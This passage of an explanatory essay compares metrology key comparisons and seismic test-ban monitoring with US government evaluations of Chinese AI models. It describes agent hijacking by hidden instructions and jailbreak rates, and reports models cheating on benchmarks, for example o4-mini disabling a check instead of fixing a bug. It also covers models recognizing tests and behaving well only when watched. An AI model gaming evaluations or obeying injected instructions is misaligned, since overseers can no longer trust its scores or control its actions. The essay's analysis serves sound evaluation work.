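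The bureau cannot force anyone to use its standards. It produces Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of legal time in most countries, and adjusts it with occasional leap seconds to keep it close to the Earth's rotation. Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026) reports that the General Conference voted in October 2026 to end these adjustments from May 20, 2027. The draft resolution in BIPM's *Projets de résolution* (2026) includes the argument for acting soon that some users might otherwise switch from UTC to the time broadcast by navigation satellites.

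### How a laboratory earns recognition

Sharing a unit doesn't guarantee that two laboratories measure it equally well. On October 14, 1999, CIPM set up an arrangement under which national institutes test one another and then accept one another's certificates. AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, by the Japanese institute, describes the aim as giving governments a secure technical basis for wider agreements on trade and regulation. An institute that wants recognition for its mass calibrations, for example, goes through these steps:

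1. It joins a key comparison, in which one institute sends the same weight to every participant in turn. Each participant measures the weight and reports a value with its uncertainty before seeing anyone else's result.
2. The participants calculate a reference value from the results.
3. They work out how far each institute is from that value.
4. The institute declares its capability, meaning the range it can measure and the smallest uncertainty it offers customers.
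5. Experts from its own region review the declaration, and then experts from other regions do. They consider the comparison results and the institute's quality system.
6. BIPM publishes the approved capability in a free online database, alongside the comparison results.

The reference value is often a weighted mean, in which a result with half the uncertainty counts four times as much:

x_ref = Σ(xᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

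Here xᵢ is the value from institute i and uᵢ is its standard uncertainty. An institute's degree of equivalence is its distance from the reference value, d = x − x_ref, together with the expanded uncertainty of that distance, U(d). Expanded means doubled, to give about 95% confidence. The institute agrees with the reference if

|d| ≤ U(d)

Suppose a laboratory's value for a one-kilogram weight is 0.020 mg above the reference value. Its standard uncertainty is 0.012 mg, the reference value's is 0.0035 mg, and the laboratory's result did not go into the reference. Then U(d) is 2 × √(0.012² + 0.0035²), or 0.025 mg. Since 0.020 is less than 0.025, the laboratory agrees. (If its result had gone into the weighted mean, the two errors would be partly the same, and the formula would subtract the second term instead of adding it.)

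If the laboratory had claimed a standard uncertainty of 0.005 mg, U(d) would have been 0.012 mg and its result would have failed. It could make almost any result pass by claiming an uncertainty of 1 mg, but that figure would appear in the public database, and customers who needed better would go elsewhere. An institute therefore loses by either overstating or understating its precision. I think this is the cleverest part of the arrangement, because it needs no inspector to catch a dishonest laboratory. However, it does need several laboratories that can make the same measurement independently, and it produces some false alarms, since about one honest result in twenty will fall outside its 95% range by chance.

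Measurements can agree with a reference value that is itself wrong. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by the Planck constant, a constant of nature, instead of a metal cylinder at Sèvres. Any institute can in principle realize the kilogram independently, but few have the equipment, and their results have not agreed closely enough for each to rely on its own. For now they all use a consensus value from comparisons that BIPM runs. The latest value took effect on March 1, 2026, and differs from the old cylinder by 12 micrograms, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

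By about 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 declared capabilities, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016). Some comparisons are hard to run without a central laboratory. BIPM has the only transportable versions of the quantum standards for voltage and resistance, which its staff take to other institutes. Its director told CIPM in March 2026 that a shared laboratory can also guarantee access to all members regardless of geopolitics. She acknowledged that some states will pay for their own reference scales anyway, for independence and to avoid relying on a single laboratory that might fail.

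### What recognition is worth

With a common reference value, each institute needs only one comparison per quantity. If 64 institutes instead had to compare their measurements in pairs, they would need 64 × 63 / 2, or 2,016, comparisons for each quantity.

The value to trade is much harder to estimate. In 2002, when the arrangement was three years old, the consultancy KPMG, working for BIPM, suggested a potential value of roughly $4 billion through lower technical barriers to trade. Nearly every large trading country joined, so there are few outsiders to compare with, and trade grew in those years for bigger reasons, such as China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The arrangement covers only calibration certificates from national institutes, so an exporter may still need a commercial laboratory to test the product and a foreign regulator willing to accept that laboratory's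 report.

In 2026 the BIPM was still collecting impact studies with the UN's industrial development agency. A government can decide whether to join without the $4 billion figure. Membership costs a small country about €60,000 a year, although the laboratory that makes membership worthwhile costs far more.

### Telling bombs from earthquakes

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests on October 31, 1958. Fallout revealed atmospheric explosions, but a small underground explosion shakes the Earth much as a small earthquake does. Two years into the talks, *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explained that the United States would sign only if the ban included an effective control system.

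Seismologists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and 1959 but could not agree on how small an explosion their instruments could detect. *Seismograph diplomacy* attributes the disagreement partly to politics, which by 1959 was influencing both governments' scientific arguments. A government had reason to find detection easy if it wanted a treaty, and hard if it wanted inspectors on the other side's territory.

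The United States responded with Vela Uniform, a research program under ARPA, the Pentagon agency that later, as DARPA, funded NIST's speech tests. Federal spending on seismology rose about thirtyfold between 1959 and 1961. The program funded university research, test explosions, and the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. By one early estimate, a full treaty-monitoring system, including sensors for atmospheric explosions, would have cost on the order of a billion dollars.

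The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes earlier sets of matching stations, which groups of seismologists ran more or less independently. In the new network, every station received the same equipment. The network got its first station in 1961 and had 52 running by the next year. By 1964 the United States had given away 75, and at its peak in the early 1970s the network had about 115, spread over most of the non-communist world.

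Each station had separate instruments for fast and slow vibrations. At a typical setting, the instruments for slow vibrations magnified the ground's motion 1,500 times, so a movement of one micrometer drew a line 1.5 millimeters high. To check this, the operator passed a known electric current through a coil, which pushed the instrument's weight with a known force, and measured the resulting mark. A seismologist could therefore compare a recording from Bolivia with one from Norway without having to wonder whether the instruments caused the difference. USGS (2014) still publishes the calibration figures for people who use the old records.

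The instruments that recorded slow waves mattered most for the test ban because they helped distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An earthquake happens along a fault that may be kilometers long and takes time to slip, while an explosion is small and sudden. As a result, when the two produce equally strong fast waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's slow waves along the surface are typically about ten times larger. According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*, the designers shaped the instruments' response to pick up surface waves from very small events, so that this comparison would work for smaller explosions.

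Vela Uniform also studied how a country could hide a nuclear test. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity would reduce its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome, using a 5.3-kiloton explosion in 1964 to make a cavity and setting off a much smaller explosion inside it in 1966. The cavity reduced the signal by a factor of about 70. Hiding a test this way was possible but less effective than Latter had feared, and a country would first have to excavate a very large cavity without being detected.

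### Open data with an undisclosed purpose

Stations sent their paper recordings to the United States, where technicians microfilmed them. Researchers anywhere could get copies. According to the National Academies, the network soon became the most widely used in seismology, and it brought modern equipment to institutions that had none.

It located many more earthquakes than before, and their positions traced narrow belts around the globe that turned out to be the edges of tectonic plates. The records also showed which way the ground first moved at each station, and therefore which way a fault had slipped. In 1967 Lynn Sykes of Columbia University used them to test a prediction by the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson. Some ridges on the ocean floor appear to have been cut and shifted sideways along a fault. Wilson expected the fault between the two pieces to slip in the opposite direction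 from the one the map suggests, because new sea floor is spreading away from both. Sykes found that it did. This was some of the best early evidence for plate tectonics, and it was funded by a weapons-control budget.

According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the American government presented the network to host countries as basic science and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. That resembles the NSA's behavior over Dual_EC_DRBG, but the consequences for users were milder, because an agency that can put a back door in an encryption standard still can't alter the record of an earthquake that a dozen other stations also recorded.

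The network had gaps where the United States most wanted data. The Soviet Union, like Canada, covered its territory with its own stations. The National Academies noted that these stations were internally calibrated, but their instruments differed from the network's. Vela Uniform still shows that publishing many measurements can serve a government's security mission, because university seismologists around the world improved the methods that the government needed. But since American intelligence also kept a separate, classified network, the program doesn't show that a government at odds with a rival will publish all of its measurements.

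### Measuring the other side's bombs

In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from a relation of roughly this form:

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude from waves through the Earth's interior, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a depends on the local rock. Americans knew a for Nevada, where they had exploded bombs of known size. But the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the cold, old rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same yield had a magnitude about 0.35 units higher at the Soviet site. Anyone who used Nevada's value for a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three, and mistake a legal 150-kiloton explosion for one of 440 kilotons.

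In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely test-ban violations, while many seismologists thought the large readings were explained by a difference in geology between the American and Soviet test sites. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion up close at its own test site, which gave both a shared calibration point. Like the institutes in a key comparison, the two countries had to measure the same thing before they could settle why their numbers differed.

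Sharing data routinely took longer. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both blocs, to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The group ran a trial in 1984, mostly with measurements that national experts had taken from their own recordings. A second trial in 1991 used the digital recordings themselves much more, so that others could take the measurements. When negotiators were finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, a third trial was already running much of the system the treaty would need.

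The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 16 laboratories and 321 monitoring stations, 170 of them seismic. The other stations detect sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles. Most of the stations are working, and they cost member states around $130 million a year. The organization in Vienna that runs them sends the data and its analysis to every member, but leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

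The treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet the stations detected all six of North Korea's announced tests from 2006 to 2017, the first of which was probably smaller than a kiloton. Countries that could not agree to be bound by the ban still pay for the measurements, perhaps because each wants to know what the others are doing.

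### Could AI institutes hold a key comparison?

AI testers have an easier job than metrologists in one respect, because every laboratory can receive an identical copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). A metal weight picks up dirt and loses atoms as it travels between laboratories. Government AI institutes have already run joint tests. A key comparison would go further by requiring each institute to publish its result with an uncertainty.

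Suppose one institute scores a model at 71% and another scores it at 68%. If each drew its own 1,000 questions at random from the same pool, each score has a standard uncertainty of about 1.5 percentage points. U(d) is then 2 × √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 4.2 points, which is larger than the 3-point gap, so the institutes agree. But if both used the same 1,000 questions, luck in drawing them cannot explain the gap, which must come from the prompts, the grading, the software around the model, or randomness in the model's answers. The institutes could find the cause by changing one of these at a time. This comparison would be cheap and would address several of the problems that CAISI's researchers list.

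It would not settle construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Seismologists could check their formula against explosions of known yield, but AI testers have no equivalent reference. The nearest equivalent is to train a model to hide a skill and see whether the test finds it, much as the Americans muffled a nuclear explosion to see whether their instruments would detect it. This can expose a bad test, but a model trained to hide a skill may not behave like one that learned to do so by itself.

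The international metrology bodies have only begun to work on AI. BIPM's strategic plan, BIPM (2026), lists AI among its opportunities because AI "opens new pathways for metrological traceability". A draft resolution for the October conference would have the committee advance "digital metrology" for AI and complex systems, particularly large sensor networks, and would invite national institutes to develop quality metrics for data and AI. In May the bureau planned an online event with UNESCO on AI and policy making. The bureau's digital staff is small, relies heavily on people from the national institutes, and spends much of its time moving the bureau's own services online.

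At the national level, NPL has worked with European partners on AI that reads heart traces, mammograms, signals from wearable devices and images of pollen. All of these systems take in physical measurements, so metrologists can trace the electrodes or the X-ray machine to a standard and calculate how input errors affect the output. A language model answering mathematics problems has no such instrument supplying its input. This work therefore extends metrology to the AI systems that suit it best, and is less useful to institutes that test chatbots for dangerous skills.

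### Why anyone would be honest

A metrology institute has to be honest because other institutes measure the same weight and publish their results. A country that tests a nuclear weapon can't stop the seismic waves from crossing its borders, where others can detect them. Neither check applies to a company or government that keeps a powerful AI model to itself. Outsiders can't measure what the model can do unless the developer gives them access, and they have to rely on the developer's assurance that they are testing the real model. A model that anyone can download is closer to the seismic case, because foreign institutes can test it without permission and check one another's results.

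The incentives in AI measurement also differ from those in trade. Exporters want foreigners to accept their measurements, so the Metre Convention mostly had to coordinate people who already wanted to agree. AI developers may want their models to score high on usefulness and low on danger, and a government may want its rival's models to look worse than its own, so the test ban is the better guide. Its negotiators assumed that each side would slant its arguments, and they ended up with a system that gives all parties the recordings and lets them judge the evidence themselves.

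AI institutes can't share everything, because their questions have to stay secret while a test is in use. Key comparisons suggest a partial solution, since participants work without seeing one another's results and everything is published at the end. An AI institute could likewise publish its procedures and uncertainties immediately, then release the questions and the model's full answers when it retires the test. Until then, foreign institutes would need confidential access to the questions to check its results, and governments will be least willing to share questions about how to build weapons.

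## What an official AI evaluation measures: the US tests of Chinese models

A government that tests its rival's AI has a motive to find fault with it. On September 30, 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center within NIST, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". CAISI later tested other Chinese models and published two of the resulting reports in July 2026, weeks after the press reported an order to stop. The reports contain enough scores and settings for readers to judge them as measurements.

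### Seven models and nineteen benchmarks

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

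In December 2025 CAISI listed the percentage of tasks that these models solved on eight of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Best US model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking contests | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.6 | 54.8 |
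| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 72.9 | 77.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 (GPT-5) | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 85.5 | 89.0 |

The news release puts the American lead in software engineering and cyber tasks at "over 20% more tasks". On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, but its score was only 12 percentage points higher. On the two hacking tests, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks.

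For the software and hacking tests, each model worked as an agent. A program passed the model's commands to a computer and returned the results until the model finished or used up its budget. In its 2026 reports, CAISI gave every model the same simple agent and measured the budget in weighted tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), output counts in full, unique input at 23% and total input at 2%. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which 1 million were unique, would use 630,000 weighted tokens. That is over the 500,000 limit for SWE-Bench Verified but within the 1 million limit for PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating programs into other programming languages.

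CAISI's security results were more lopsided. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow such instructions. Some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in a simulated office. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. The American models answered 8%. The 94% is easier to interpret than the "12 times", which could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%.

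One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini.

### Lutnick's conclusions and CAISI's results

Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" was true of hacking, but V3.1 came within about a point of the best American model on MMLU-Pro, beat Opus 4 on three of the eight tests in the table, and beat gpt-oss on six. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could not use GPT-5 or Opus 4, and might reasonably have chosen DeepSeek based on the same scores.

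Lutnick also concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one company's models, so a buyer can't use its results to judge French or Canadian ones. The security finding doesn't hold for every Chinese company either. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and none succeeded.

The harshest criticism came from Hartford, whose *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford, who develops uncensored open models and so has an interest in the dispute, points out that CAISI found no back doors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. The phrase "security risk" blurs the difference between a model that attackers can easily fool and one that spies on its user. DeepSeek's own app sends prompts to servers in China, but a downloaded copy of the model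 can run without sending them anywhere.

Some of Hartford's other objections are weaker. He writes that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. He is right that more open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, would have helped to show whether the weakness was specific to DeepSeek or common to open models.

The security comparison also depends on whether the filters around a model are tested with it. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested American products with the filters their companies run around them, and tested the Chinese models without added filters, the form in which someone hosting them would get them. This is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between the two, but not a fair test of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

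### Political content

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Deciding whether a political narrative is misleading takes more judgment than marking a mathematics answer, and in this case the people deciding worked for a rival government. Hartford complains that CAISI looked for Chinese bias but not American bias.

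Other researchers have found the same tendency. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and DeepSeek R1 failed all ten in both languages. With so few questions, though, the score of a model that passed five would have a 95% interval of about ±31 percentage points.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's responses depart from those of other models, which avoids having to choose correct answers. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, R1 departed more than the comparison models in all ten categories. But the version of R1 that Amazon hosts did not, so a result for "DeepSeek R1" may depend on who runs the model. The comparison models were also mostly Western, and Western models might have looked unusual if compared with a Chinese set.

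The language of the questions also affects the results. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. An American firm that used the model only in English would care mostly about the English figure.

### Eight months behind, or four

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. To combine many benchmarks into one figure, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

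p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties together, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and put ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put V4's lag at eight months.

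Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that most of the gap came from three of the nine benchmarks that CAISI gave V4:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% |

On the other six tests, V4 was never more than 7 points behind. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, although mathematics had three tests and hacking and abstract reasoning had one each. Applied to these nine tests alone, that rule would give the three in the table half of the total weight. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 questions because they aren't public.

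CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good answer to any charge of cherry-picking but doesn't settle which abilities deserve a fifth of the weight. Private tests are the best protection against a model that has seen the questions, and V4 did worse on them, as one would expect if its public scores were inflated. But V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public, so it may simply be worse at these kinds of task.

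The ±28 does not account for CAISI's choice of benchmarks, and other choices give different lags. Epoch AI, a research group, compared open and closed models instead of Chinese and American ones, and found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that V4 did worse on a simulated attack on a company network than a model released seven months earlier. Even Brand and Lambert disagree, since Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, had already argued that a single number doesn't show which abilities differ.

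CAISI published some results that favored Chinese models, which suggests it wasn't only trying to flatter American companies. It reported in its key findings that V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. It also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it was released.

### What a margin of error leaves out

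Suppose that model A answers 65% of 500 test questions correctly. Its 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) = 0.042

or about ±4.2 percentage points. Model B scores 70% on a separate set of 500 questions. The uncertainty of the difference combines both errors:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 500) = 0.058

B's lead is therefore 5 points, give or take 5.8, and might be luck. If both models answer the same 500 questions, the tester can reduce this uncertainty by looking only at the questions that just one of them solved. If B alone solves 50 questions and A alone solves 25, the uncertainty falls to about 3.4 points, and B's lead is unlikely to be luck. CAISI gave its models the same tasks, which is one of the strengths of its design.

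CAISI's reporting of uncertainty improved. Its December 2025 table had no error bars, although its version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks when CAISI reviewed its logs that autumn. A score of 66.7% on 15 tasks has a margin of error of roughly ±24 points if the tasks are meant to represent software flaws in general. By July 2026, CAISI was printing a standard error beside almost every score. On PortBench, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 and V4 scored 43.8 ± 5.4, so a reader can see that the test does not show which model is better.

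These formulas account only for chance in which questions are drawn, so they miss contamination (test questions in the training data). Suppose a model can solve 60% of fresh questions but has memorized the answers to 100 of the 500 test questions. It will score 68%. With 50,000 questions and the same share memorized, the interval would shrink to ±0.4 points, but the score would still be 8 points too high.

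Agents can also look up answers during the test. NIST reports that CAISI searched its logs and found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench challenges by finding the answers online in three cases, and OpenAI's o3 in one. No DeepSeek model had done this. On CVE-Bench, several models, including Opus 4, produced the required effect on a server without exploiting the intended flaw. GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check that had exposed one bug instead of fixing the bug. Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. CAISI deserves credit for publishing these cases, because the cheating raised some American scores in a comparison that was supposed to show American superiority.

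Weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out a model's best work, has the opposite effect. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 and noted that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The standard errors on those tests were between 0.8 and 1.4 points. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on two of the three tests, but a 5% drop would have put it behind on all three.

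Brand and Lambert make the same criticism of CAISI's agents. Companies train their models to work with elaborate coding tools, but CAISI gave every model a simple loop with a fixed budget. Brand and Lambert cite Bun, a programming tool ported from one language to another in a million-line change, as evidence that tests like PortBench understate what is possible. Using one agent throughout makes the models easier to compare, but it favors those that suit that agent. Letting each company supply its own agent would measure the company's engineering along with its model, which might be more useful to a buyer than to a researcher.

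### Could the test have found the danger?

Some models can detect when they are being tested. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. Repeating the tests would have produced the same false reading more precisely. Similarly, if a model behaved well only during tests, repeating them would not show whether it was safe.

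Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. The report argues that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed this argument in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. The review calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and expresses doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

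Chemists deal with this problem by stating a detection limit. A laboratory that finds no lead in drinking water also reports the smallest amount its method would have found, which it establishes by testing samples with known amounts of lead added. Without that limit, "no lead" could mean clean water or a bad instrument. METR doubts Anthropic's reassuring result because it may likewise reflect a bad test. The same doubt applies to any government finding that a model is safe. It applies less to CAISI's findings against DeepSeek, since sending phishing emails shows that an agent can be hijacked.

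METR's review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. In November METR published a second kind of assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR had much more access this time, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could tell readers that evidence was missing and roughly what kind, but they still have to trust its interpretation of that evidence.

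### Units, references and traceability

AI evaluation shares a few features with metrology. An open-weight model makes an excellent reference object because every laboratory can copy it exactly. Before trusting its results for DeepSeek V4, CAISI checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing the score that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond. This resembles checking a scale with a known weight, except that the known value came from DeepSeek.

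Units are a harder problem, because 5% of the tasks on GPQA is not comparable to 5% of the tasks on PortBench. Differences on CAISI's ability scale can be interpreted in terms of odds, but only if a single ability explains success on every task, and the numbers would change with a new set of benchmarks. "Months behind" is easy to understand but is the worst of these units, because the amount of progress in a month depends on how fast American companies are improving.

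The evaluations mostly lack traceability. An outsider can repeat the public tests on DeepSeek's weights, but not PortBench or the private hijacking test. In July 2026 CAISI also measured some American models with their outer safeguards switched off, versions the public can't get. No chain of comparisons connects the hijacking rate in a simulated office to the rate in a real one.

On July 8, 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks on a web browser's code. Fifteen days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for the same model on the same test. The change is more than twice the stated standard error, and the most likely cause is a difference in setup. The main result still holds, since Kimi K3 scored 32% and the best American models scored much higher. But metrology institutes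 would need to explain a shift of that size in a key comparison.

### When the measurement is also an argument

The news release put Lutnick's statement above CAISI's findings, and readers treated them as one document. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the report would build support for banning DeepSeek from government devices. Hartford cited Lutnick's statement as proof that the evaluation was "industrial policy", though he accepted some of its findings, such as DeepSeek's weakness to jailbreaks. A Secretary of Commerce had attacked the bureau's battery tests in 1953 because they hurt an American company. Lutnick's praise for the bureau's successors in 2025, given because their tests helped American companies, was more comfortable for the staff but no better for the results' credibility abroad.

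President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI's reports use American models as the standard of comparison. This choice of subject means that, even if every score is accurate, the public learns much more from the series about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones. Readers would need equally detailed public reports on American models, including their failures, to correct for that.

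A testing center also gains political protection when its findings are useful in arguments. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, partly because it had shown "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compared with American ones. If that is why senators defend the center, its staff will know which findings its defenders want. CAISI's reports on V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggest that the staff had not given in to that pressure by July 2026. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 test added a second government's name to the results, but Britain is an American ally, and confirmation from a Chinese laboratory would be much more convincing.

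## Interpretability as a candidate for public funding

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every evaluation that CAISI runs. Interpretability researchers hope to identify such a model by examining its internal computations as well as its answers. In 2025 some of them urged the US government to fund this research because it would keep the country ahead in AI. The administration adopted the idea within months but has committed little money to it.

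### Three documents from 2025

The boldest version of this argument came in March 2025, when Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) advised the White House on its coming AI Action Plan. They wrote in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that "Dominance in AI will come from achieving interpretability." They compared interpretability to biochemistry, which let drug companies work from an understanding of genes and chemistry instead of guessing at remedies. They also compared American AI companies to AOL, which was worth $350 billion when it controlled access to the internet for millions of people, but lost out to companies such as Google that made the web's contents usable. Bau and colleagues think companies selling access to closed models are repeating AOL's mistake.

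Three of the submission's signatories had a stake in whether interpretability received public funding. Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research facility for which the submission requests sustained funding. McGrath co-founded Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability, and a third signatory co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that audits models under contract.

A June 2025 memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, is more cautious and more practical. It makes three recommendations:

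1. Fund basic research through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results.
2. Sign research agreements under which companies and interpretability groups look for security flaws in AI systems and fix them.
3. Favor interpretable systems in federal purchasing, by counting ignorance of a system's workings as part of its cost.

The memo's case for hurrying rests on two forecasts. AI companies thought that reliably understanding a model's internals could take five to ten years, while some experts expected AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. In the intervening years, a government would have to choose between using powerful systems it didn't understand and falling behind.

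The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), concedes that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes a research program led by DARPA, priority for interpretability in the next national research plan, and a hackathon for academics to test AI systems. Breaking Defense pointed out that the plan recommends these actions but does not order them. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues welcomed the interpretability item in *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), but warned that the plan would stay aspirational without money, staff and deadlines.

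### From understanding to advantage

All three documents rely on roughly the same chain of reasoning. Researchers learn how models work, developers use that knowledge to make models more reliable, and cautious institutions then adopt AI that they would otherwise have refused. The United States gains an advantage over its rivals as a result.

The memo suggests that interpretability could improve reliability by helping developers correct outdated facts in a model, remove dangerous knowledge and block jailbreaks. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some evidence of its usefulness in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they used individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, as safety tools. Adjusting neurons changed the model's behavior about as well as established methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though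 usually less well than a classifier trained on labeled examples. A company that only wanted a filter would do better to train the classifier, which requires no understanding of the model.

Their result on "unlearning" is more impressive. Developers use unlearning to make a model forget hazardous material, and they usually check whether it worked by quizzing the model afterward. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work at Anthropic, found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A buyer who saw only the low quiz score would have thought the model was safe. Interpretability can find this kind of error when an outside test misses it.

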